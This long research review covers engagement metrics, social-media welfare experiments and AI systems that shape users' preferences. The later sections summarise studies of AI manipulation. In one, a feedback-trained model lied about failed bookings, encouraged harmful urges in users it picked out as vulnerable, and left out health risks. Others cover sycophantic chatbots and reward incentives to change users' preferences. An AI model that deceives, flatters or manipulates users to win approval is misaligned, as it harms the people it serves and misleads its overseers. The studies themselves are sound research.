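Her session has two parts. In the first, system 2 is still interested. Since it loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second part, system 2 has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. They are worth nothing to her, and each costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing. Adding the two parts gives

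expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1. The table compares two kinds of content.

| | Content she wants | Content she can't resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that system 2 wants more (q) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance that an item appeals to system 1 (p) | 0 | 5/6 |
| Items while system 2 is interested | 10 | 5 |
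| Items after system 2 has had enough | 0 | 5 |
| Average session | 10 items | 10 items |
| Expected welfare | 10 × (2 − 1) = 10 | 5 × (2 − 1) − 5 × 1 = 0 |

A company that looks only at average session length sees ten items in both cases. In the first case, the user gains ten units of welfare. In the second case, she loses as much welfare in the second half of the session as she gained in the first half.

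More detailed records of session length don't always help measure welfare. If p and q swap values in the second case, so that q is 5/6 and p is 0.8, every possible session length is as likely as before. But her expected welfare is now 2, because on average she is interested for six items and stuck for four.

The model also explains why a heavy user may suddenly quit. Her System 2 can foresee what usually happens in a session, and she stays away altogether if she expects it to leave her worse off. This could happen if the company keeps q at 0.8 and gradually makes its content more moreish.

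| Moreishness (p) | Average session | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | She stops coming | 0 |

The user's welfare falls the whole time her sessions are getting longer. The company sees the sessions double in length, which looks like success, and then she leaves. If the company chooses the content that produces the longest sessions, she will get nothing out of the platform.

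Moreish content is not always bad, because what appeals to system 1 may also be worth more to system 2. If the value of an item rises with moreishness from 2 to 2 + 0.8p, the user's welfare rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9 and the average session is nearly 14 items. Longer sessions can also be worse for someone with perfect self-control. A person learning to fix a tap might watch ten rambling videos worth 1.2 each, for a net gain of 2, when five good ones worth 2 each would have given a net gain of 5.

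Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies look for other clues. Content is probably moreish if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, or if many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, since the break gives system 2 a chance to decide. Companies can also ask people how much of their time on the platform they regret.

All of this concerns weak self-control. The model assumes that what users see doesn't change what they want, and that whatever their reflective system 2 wants is good for them. If a person's reflective wishes have adapted to a lack of alternatives, the model still counts satisfying those wishes as a gain.

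Her alternatives also affect the result through W. Suppose the user in the second column has emptier evenings, so that W is 0.5 instead of 1. Her sessions still average ten items, but her expected welfare is now 5 instead of 0. The platform hasn't improved. It is better for her only compared with a worse evening, just as a job at $2 an hour is better only compared with one at $1.

### Users who try to steer the algorithm

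Users can also try to change what an algorithm shows them, for instance by skipping a song so the app stops suggesting similar ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models when this is worth the effort. In this model, system 2 decides whether to start an item, and system 1 decides how long to stay with it.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Whenever she starts one of the singer's songs, she listens for a long time. An algorithm that maximises listening time will therefore keep suggesting the singer. To get calm music, she has to turn down songs she would have enjoyed a little.

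The hardest case is one where other listeners' behaviour pushes the algorithm strongly towards the singer. Let b be the benefit she gets from calm music and a the smaller benefit she gets from the singer. Turning the singer down then pays off only if the number of suggestions she looks ahead is greater than

b/(b − a)

If calm music is worth 10 to a listener and the singer's songs are worth 8, she has to look more than five suggestions ahead to see a reason to refuse the songs. If they are worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 ahead, because she gives up almost as much by refusing a song as a better suggestion would bring. A listener who does not look that far ahead accepts every song by the singer, so her record is the same as that of a fan who wanted nothing else.

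A signal that takes a little effort to send can make steering easier. Suppose the app has a "not interested" button that takes her one unit of effort to find and press, and that she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. By Shirali's formula, she has to look only 3.5 suggestions ahead instead of five. She can tell the algorithm what she wants by pressing the button and still play the singer some of the time.

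This makes such a click better evidence than another ten minutes of listening. Clicking takes effort and brings no immediate pleasure, so she probably wouldn't bother unless she wanted different suggestions. Not clicking is much weaker evidence, since she may not be thinking ahead. The model also assumes that users know what benefits them, but a person whose preferences have adapted would see no reason to press the button.

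Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps validating a user's feelings may prolong their conversations but delay her progress. Shirali's model treats her interests as fixed during a session, although a chatbot may also change what she wants.

### Happier without Facebook, but only for money

These models show only what could happen, so economists have also run experiments in which they pay people to leave social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61% asked for less than $102. The team paid a randomly chosen part of this group $102 to deactivate and compared them with the rest of the group.

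Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day for the average person. People spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. Their score on an index of well-being, which included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. An improvement of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and is 25–40% as large as the effect of psychological treatments such as therapy. Around 80% of those who left agreed that leaving had been good for them. Those who left also knew less about current events.

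A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid some to leave for six weeks and the rest to leave for only the first week. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the team adjusted for the many other outcomes tested.

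In the 2020 experiment, people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The results therefore mostly compare these two platforms with other apps rather than with life offline. Both experiments also excluded people who wanted more money to leave than the researchers offered, so we learn least about the people who place the highest value on the platforms.

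Most people want a good deal of money to leave Facebook. In the 2018 experiment, with the sample weighted to resemble American Facebook users, the median sum people wanted for leaving for four weeks was $100 and the mean was $180. Multiplied by 172 million users, the mean gives about $31 billion for four weeks. Economists including Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers use sums like these to estimate what free digital services are worth to their users.

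These sums depend on how much people need money as well as on how much they like the service. Someone who is behind on rent might leave Facebook for $20, though she would miss it as much as a richer person who asks for $200. Adding up the sums gives the richer person's attachment ten times the weight.

It is still puzzling that people demand $100 to do something that makes them slightly happier. Part of the answer may be that they use Facebook to follow the news or keep in touch as well as to feel good, and they may care about these things even when doing them doesn't improve their mood. A hedonist would judge their welfare by the surveys, while someone who holds the preference-satisfaction theory would judge it by the sums they demand, as long as they know what they are giving up. Allcott and colleagues leave open which measure should take priority.

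One experiment gives some reason to doubt that people know how much Facebook benefits them. After being paid to spend four weeks without it, people lowered the sum they wanted for another four weeks away by up to 14%, compared with those who had not been paid to leave. They may have found life without Facebook better than they had expected.

These people came to think less of Facebook after going without it, and learning or a weaker habit explains this better than sour grapes does. They could have gone back at any time by giving up the payment. Elster also expects an adapted preference to reverse when the lost option returns, but several weeks after the experiment they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the others. The change fits von Weizsäcker's use of "adaptive" more closely than Elster's, because people valued Facebook more when they were used to having it.

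### Habit and weak self-control

Habit and weak self-control are easy to confuse, because both can keep a person on her phone. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song say a person has a habit if using an app today makes her want it more tomorrow, and weak self-control if she uses it more today than she would have chosen in advance. They tested for both in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

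To test for habit, the team offered some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had not been offered money, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. If the money had been their only reason to cut back, their use should have returned to normal straight away.

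To test for weak self-control, researchers let some people set daily time limits on their own apps. They could not immediately override most of these limits. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits. Someone who fully endorsed their own app use would have no reason to pay for limits on it.

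People only partly understood these tendencies. They correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their phone use even after the payments ended. But those told about the payments three weeks ahead hardly cut back before they began, although a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. People who weren't offered the payments also repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about six minutes a day.

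The team combined these results in a mathematical model and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, without self-control problems. The estimate includes the effect of habit, since an extra hour of use today makes the apps more tempting tomorrow. It depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were using their phones more.

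The effect also varied widely around the average. For 22% of participants, weak self-control added less than ten minutes a day, and for 32% it added more than an hour. A company that treated every extra minute as a sign of benefit would be most wrong about the second group, who also give it more usage data to learn from.

*Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that weak self-control costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. It compares this with estimates that a single platform brings its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in benefits a year. A person can spend too long on something and still be better off for having it. However, the comparison relies on how much money people demand to leave a platform, so it is only as reliable as those sums.

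The brief also distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both make people stay longer, but people choosing in advance would choose not to have the addictive ones. Suppose automatic playback and a better search function each add ten minutes to the average session. If users switch off playback for the coming week but keep the search, only the ten minutes added by search are evidence of a benefit. The distinction also matters in court, where a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

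Habit and weak self-control are not adaptation in Elster's sense. He classes addiction separately, and someone who sets a time limit on her use of an app still wants to use it less than she does. A habit also need not be bad for the user, since it may reflect learning, as when a person enjoys a language course more as she progresses.

### Staying because everyone else stays

A person with excellent self-control may still spend her evenings on a platform that she wishes did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with TikTok and Instagram. According to their policy brief on the same experiment, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on three situations.

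First, the students said how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Users wanted $55 on average for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then told them that the other participants at their university would also get offers to leave, so the network would probably shrink. The averages fell to $39 and $37, as we would expect if users value a platform partly because other people are on it.

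Finally, the students put a price on having all participants at their university leave together. The average user was now willing to pay $24 for everyone to leave TikTok for four weeks and $6 for everyone to leave Instagram. The researchers attached real money to the choices to encourage honest answers. For instance, a student who named too high a price for leaving could miss an offer she would have liked to accept.

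These averages allow a rough comparison of three outcomes for a typical user. The table assigns a value of zero to four weeks in which everyone leaves, and its figures depend on the assumption that the sums can be added.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone stays, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone stays except her | −$24 − $55 = −$79 | −$6 − $47 = −$53 |

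An observer could correctly infer from the user's behaviour that she prefers using TikTok to leaving it alone, a difference worth $55 to her. But the observer would be wrong to infer that TikTok is good for her, because she would be $24 better off if nobody used it. She can only choose whether to use TikTok while other people do, and no amount of data about that choice reveals how she ranks either option against nobody using it.

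Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each new user makes life a little worse for non-users, because they miss more of what their friends are talking about. Among users who would prefer a platform not to exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for using it. When the researchers asked about a maps app, which has no social side, only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without it.

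The evidence that the trap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The prices TikTok users named imply that 60% of them would be better off if everyone left for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figures were 46% by price and 57% by direct question. A four-week break differs from abolishing a platform, but that difference alone can't explain why the price-based figure is higher for TikTok and lower for Instagram. Even the lowest of these figures is about a third of users. The participants were all students, who may fear missing out more than older people do. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that helps groups take breaks from social media together.

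The trap weakens the case for the $31 billion estimate. The Facebook users in the 2018 experiment named a price for leaving while others stayed, so their answers may include compensation for being left out. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) finds that users' connections consistently account for an important part of the value of four platforms. But a person may value her connections because she enjoys their company or because she dreads being the only one absent, and she would name a high price for leaving in either case.

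A company can increase engagement by making it more unpleasant to stay away. TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them. If more people sign up as a result, the numbers will look the same as if the product had improved.

Like the quarry worker who would leave tomorrow for a safer job, the students in the trap want something better than they have, which Elster counts as evidence against adaptation. They are choosing sensibly from options that other people's choices have made worse. Unlike the quarry worker, they could create the better option themselves if they managed to agree to leave together.

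### What people say they want to see

These experiments concern whether people use a platform and for how long. The same doubt applies to each post an algorithm ranks, and one way to check it is to ask users about the posts they are shown. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the tweets and asked the user about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

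Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses the tweets. In the survey, people rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's choices were angrier and more hostile towards the other political side, and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side.

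Suppose a person who can't stand a certain politician stops to read every angry tweet about him. An algorithm that learns from her pauses will show her more of them, even though she would say she doesn't want them. This is close to Kleinberg's system 1 and suggests that engagement is a worse guide to what people want in politics than in other subjects. Another possible explanation is that she enjoys the angry tweets but would rather not admit it in a survey.

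Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets for each user by that user's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but largely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had already picked half of them, so a larger pool might give a different result.

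A user who had come to accept hostile political tweets would probably say that she wanted them, so the low ratings suggest that many users had not adapted in this way. The slightly higher ratings for the algorithm's choices as a whole are harder to interpret, because people may like those tweets for their own sake or may have come to like whatever the site usually shows them. The latest tweets aren't a neutral standard either, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm once recommended.

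### What an adapted user would do

The clearest signs of trouble in these studies are people's unmet wishes, which their own behaviour does not satisfy, such as to stop sooner, to see less anger, or to live on a campus without TikTok. Someone whose preferences had adapted would have no such wish, so she would be much harder to identify.

Suppose a man moves for work to a town where he knows nobody. For the first year he wants company in the evenings but finds none. Gradually, and without noticing, he stops wanting it. He now thinks that other people are tiring and that he really prefers watching videos. In Kleinberg's model, he would belong in the column with ten welcome items and a welfare of 10, because on reflection he is happy to keep watching.

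The table shows how we expect people to respond to three of these studies' methods, depending on what keeps them on a platform.

| Reason for staying | Sets limits on her own use? | Would pay for everyone to leave? | Says she wants to see what she is shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | No | No | Yes |
| Habit | Only if she regrets it | Usually not | Not always |
| Weak self-control | Yes, if she is aware of it | Perhaps, to avoid temptation | Often not |
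| Social trap | Usually not, if she would miss out alone | Yes | Not always |
| Adaptive preference | No | No | Yes |

These methods can detect weak self-control and social traps, but they can't distinguish an adaptive preference from enjoyment. In the survey for *Digital Addiction*, about 42% of people did not want to change how much they used their phones. Most of them may have been right. Some may have adapted their preferences, like the man in the new town, but neither their answers nor their screen time would show it.

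A deactivation experiment also would not show whether the man's preference depends on his lack of company. If researchers paid him to leave for four weeks, he might be bored and go back, because he still wouldn't know anyone. They would have to change his social circumstances, for example by giving randomly chosen newcomers a place in a local choir or football team. If those people then watched far fewer videos, their earlier hours online would seem to be poor evidence of how they wanted to live. Even then, some of them might have wanted company all along, like the quarry worker who never stopped wanting a safer job.

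## When the system shapes the preferences it learns from

The man in the new town stopped wanting company because he had none. Suppose his video app had contributed to this by getting a little better each week at filling his evenings. His longer sessions would then go back into the app's training data as evidence that it had learned his tastes.

### Learning a taste or creating it

A system shows a person something, and what she sees changes what she wants or what she counts as good. Her clicks and ratings change to match, and the developer reads the change as success and trains the next version on it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, conclude that it becomes impossible to know whether such a system is doing a good job or has only changed its users.

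Suppose a woman clicks on half of the videos a recommender shows her, and six months later she clicks on 90%. The recommender may have got better at finding videos she likes, or she may have come to like the kind it shows. To find out which, the company could show her a random sample of videos again. If she responds as she did at the start, the recommender has probably got better. If she now ignores subjects she used to enjoy, she has changed. The company would still need to compare her with similar people who used a different recommender to know whether its own recommender caused the change.

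A recommender can shape preferences without anyone planning it. People tend to like what they see often, and recommenders show popular items more often, which makes those items more popular still. Ashton and Franklin think this makes the audience narrower and more predictable, which suits the system's owners.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that training a recommender to maximise long-term results can also reward it for moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They propose predicting these shifts from past data and penalising the recommender when it pushes users beyond "safe" shifts, such as those that would happen without it. So far they have tested this on simulated users.

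### Wants, beliefs and approval

A smoker who hopes to quit could give a chatbot better ratings if it made her stop wanting to quit. The chatbot could also get better ratings by persuading her that smoking is less harmful than it is, or by praising her willpower without changing how much she wants to quit.

If the chatbot has only won her approval, she still wants to quit but her rating is misleading, so a better question might reveal what she wants. If it has given her a false belief, telling her the truth may restore her wish to quit. If it has changed what she wants, she may answer every question honestly, know all the facts and still prefer to smoke. Only this last case resembles an adaptive preference, and it is the hardest to detect.

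### What counts as manipulation

Elster distinguishes manipulation, in which someone deliberately changes another person's wants, from adaptation, which can happen without anyone else's involvement. When an AI system changes a person's wants, it is unclear what would count as deliberate, since the developers may want only more engagement and the software may have no purposes in the ordinary sense.

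In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training, though it may never act on that incentive, for example because it had too little data to discover the tactic. They count a system as intending an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour serves its objective, and they make no claim about whether it has a mind. One sign of intent would be that the system keeps its influence by changing tactics when circumstances change.

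Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to test, because users may be wrong about how a system works and may report an influence only because they were asked about it. Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The person's earlier self is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news app keeps someone informed.

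Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, take another approach. They distinguish manipulation from permissible change by asking which preferences a person would like to have and how she would like to acquire them. Someone who dislikes mushrooms but wishes she enjoyed them might welcome an app that gradually changed her taste. To support this approach, the paper cites Colburn's objection to hidden influences.

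In a separate paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Ashton and Franklin drop the requirement that manipulation be hidden. They describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission. This seems right, because a gambler may know exactly how a slot machine keeps her playing and still be manipulated by it. They suggest that a recommender could ask users before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers.

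They concede that a system might first change what people wish to want and then honestly get their permission. Permission also does little to protect someone like Friedman's obedient wife, who would gladly agree to become more obedient.

### A reward that the system can change

In the standard mathematical description of a learning system, a fixed reward function scores each action the system takes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function depend on the state of mind, written θ, of the person judging the system. This includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgment. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world.

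Write R_θ(a) for the score that a person in state θ gives to action a. If the system takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, there are at least three ways to total the scores:

- by initial preferences: R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₀(a₁) + R_θ₀(a₂) + …
- by the preferences of each moment: R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …
- by final preferences, where θ_T is the person's state at the end: R_θ_T(a₀) + R_θ_T(a₁) + R_θ_T(a₂) + …

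In their main example, Bob can be in one of two states. In his original state, he does not believe in conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him some, he becomes a believer and remains one for as long as it keeps showing them. If it stops, he returns to his original state.

| | Score for leaving Bob alone | Score for showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | 10 | −100 |
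| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Over three rounds, the totals are as follows.

| | Initial preferences | Preferences of each moment | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone every time | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Show him conspiracy theories every time | −300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 300 |

A system that follows Bob's initial preferences should leave him alone, while one that follows his final preferences should convert him, and he will be delighted with the result. The two Bobs disagree even if we can't compare their strength of feeling. The original Bob scores being left alone at 30 and being converted at −300, while the believer scores being converted at 300 and being left alone at −300. The last two columns of the table do require such a comparison, because they set one Bob's scores against the other's. We can't get that comparison from people's choices between answers.

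If we do make the comparison and add up the scores of each moment, the result depends on how many rounds the system plans for. Over H rounds, converting Bob scores −100 + 100(H − 1) and leaving him alone scores 10H, so converting him scores higher if the system plans for three or more rounds. Even a tiny advantage per round is enough if the system plans far enough ahead. If the believer scored conspiracy theories at 11 instead of 100, converting him would score higher from 112 rounds on, which is less than four months for an app he opens every day.

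Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where a change from one to the other cannot be reversed. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that adds up the scores from each moment and looks far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

Existing methods correspond only roughly to these totals. Recommenders that learn from engagement over time come closest to using the preferences of each moment. Standard RLHF is closer to using final preferences, because people rate an answer after it may have influenced them.

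### Why no simple rule removes the problem

Many people would want the system to respect Bob's initial preferences but to nudge Diana against hers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she hates being nudged. Once she is energised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same scores as Bob, so a rule that uses only the scores has to treat them alike.

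The table shows what eight rules recommend when Bob and Diana start in their original states and the system plans for at least three rounds.

| Whose preferences count | Influence Bob and Diana? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Yes | Ignores everyone the person used to be |
| The person's at the start | No | Would keep Bob a believer if he began as one |
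| Those she would have had without the system | No | Gives up on helping her to develop better ones |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | No | May leave the system little to do |
| The person's for the next action only | No | Misses later costs, as with clickbait |
| One set that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | The designers must know which set is right |
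| Every set she could come to have, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | No | May rule out everything except inaction |

Going by initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences will last. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

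Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. With a short horizon, the system has less time to benefit from influencing users' preferences, but it also doesn't account for delayed harms, such as users losing trust after clicking on clickbait.

One could object that the scores leave out what matters, which is that Bob has probably acquired false beliefs while Diana has only got over being tired. Carroll and colleagues accept that it would be strange to treat every change of belief or appetite as a change of preference. They suggest that a system might score actions by what the person would think if her beliefs were correct. This might help in Bob's case, but somebody would have to decide which beliefs are correct. It would not help with someone like the man in the new town, who has made no factual mistake.

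### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit its users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, on thumbs up or down from other language models playing the users. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process. The conversations began from about 128,000 starting points in four kinds of situation.

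| Situation | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To lie that it had booked the ticket, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Feeling good after trying it | To leave out the risks |
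| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In a further test of the therapy chatbot, only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of character traits, such as being easily led, and treated everyone else properly.

A hypothetical example shows why targeting increases approval. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and that harmful encouragement raises their approval rate from 50% to 90%. Encouraging only them gains eight thumbs-up. If the same treatment halves the thumbs-up from the other 980 users, encouraging everyone loses hundreds. With targeting, a company that looks at the average would see a gain of less than one percentage point and no sign of trouble.

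Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little difference between the harmful models and the original. Mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some situations, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about bookings and more often steer users away from making one.

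This is good evidence that training on approval can produce deception that no one asked for. It doesn't show how often real users reward harm, because the team set up the simulated users to do so. It also doesn't show that preferences changed. The therapy users already had the urge, the booking users acquired a false belief, and the political users heard their own views repeated. Users who were unsure about smoking come closest to a changed preference, since the model made them more likely to try it, but Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

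### Flattery and companionship in real use

User feedback failed to reveal a harm in the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said that small tests with users had looked good before the launch, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company relied on the favourable results and launched the update, then withdrew it within days, which is too soon to learn much about whether flattery changed what people wanted. The episode shows that users can approve of responses that are not useful to them, and that a few careful testers may notice this before it appears in average ratings.

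Experiments on flattery measure its effects on people as well as on their ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

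A company that trained on those ratings would make its model more flattering. The experiments show a change in people's beliefs about who was right in one conflict and in what they intended to do about it. They don't show that anyone came to care less about friendship in general. A woman who refuses to apologise because a chatbot told her she did nothing wrong may value her friend as much as before.

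Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring wants in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They ran randomised trials with 3,532 people and adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. People found moderately relationship-seeking models the most appealing. They showed signs of continuing to want the AI, but a month of extensive use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

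This is direct evidence against treating return visits as a sign of benefit. Whether the trials show a changed preference depends on why people kept wanting the AI. If they had come to prefer its company to that of friends, their preferences would have changed in the relevant sense. But they might only have formed a habit, and still prefer an evening with friends whenever one was available.

In a later experiment, Kachra, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India as they discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI model. When prompted to manipulate participants, the model did so and was able to change what they believed and did. This makes it more plausible that a system could learn such tactics from feedback, but here the researchers instructed the model to use them. A person can also change her mind about an investment,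 and act on it, while still wanting the same thing, such as a secure retirement.

Together, the studies with real people give strong evidence that approval can rise without any benefit, and good evidence that chatbots can change beliefs and intentions. Evidence that chatbots lastingly change what people want is still weak. A direct test would have to ask people to rank the same options before and after months of use, and again after a break from the system.

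### Steering how preferences develop

If systems will influence people's preferences anyway, developers could try to make that influence good. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment* that a system should aim for a person's well-being over time while respecting five limits on how it may change her.

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set her short-term wants against her longer-term commitments.
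- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not add to the factual errors behind her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

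These limits can distinguish Bob from Diana. Once converted, Bob would endorse the change, so reflective endorsement alone would allow it, but the conversion adds to his factual errors. Diana's trainer tells her nothing false. The proposal works here because it uses information about which beliefs are true, which the scores don't include.

Bounded influence is harder to apply than it sounds. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person is expected to have with the system to those expected under some baseline, measure the gap at each moment, and add up the gaps. Suppose a reader would otherwise spend half her reading time on long articles, and an app lowers this to 48%, 45%, 41% and 36% over four weeks. The gaps are 2, 5, 9 and 14 points, or 30 in total. Another app lowers it to 42% in the first week and keeps it there. Its gap is 8 points each week, or 32 in total, so it counts as the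 greater influence even though she ends up closer to the baseline. Any lasting change, even a welcome one, would eventually exceed a fixed limit on the total.

The result also depends on the baseline, which someone has to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. It is also inadequate for the tenant who no longer wants a dry flat, because it leaves her content with the damp. But a system that revives her wish for something better acts on its designers' view of what is good for her.

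The main objection is therefore that steering is a form of influence and gives developers a reason to shape people's preferences deliberately. A company could describe almost any change as growth, and users whose preferences had changed might sincerely agree. Kanwal and Tran reply that no system people use for long can be neutral, so it is better to state the limits openly than to leave the outcome to whatever maximises engagement. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a system with no influence, but it doesn't explain why a developer should set the limits.

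Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. This fits the two examples well. People hire a trainer partly to push them when they don't feel like exercising, but they don't ask a video app to change their view of the world. Diana could also tell the trainer in advance how much nudging she will accept, and dismiss it if it goes too far. Bob can do neither if he doesn't know the app is changing him, and once it has changed him, he will see no reason to complain.

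## Whether and how feedback should be corrected

Once an app has changed Bob so much that he sees no reason to complain, more ratings from him won't reveal the change. Developers therefore have to decide whether to correct feedback before training on it. Different corrections address different faults, such as missing information or weak self-control, so developers need some idea of what is wrong with the data before choosing one.

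### Informed preferences

An old proposal is to go by people's informed preferences instead of their actual ones. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Harsanyi thinks welfare economics and ethics should count Ron as preferring medicine A, because he would ask for it if he knew the medical facts.

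Harsanyi also sets aside "spurious" preferences. These include compulsions, such as washing one's hands dozens of times a day, and preferences people talk themselves into because they seem fashionable. In a 1986 essay, the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of screening "laundering" preferences, and he defended screening out some preferences, such as a racist's wish to see other people do badly, before a society counts them.

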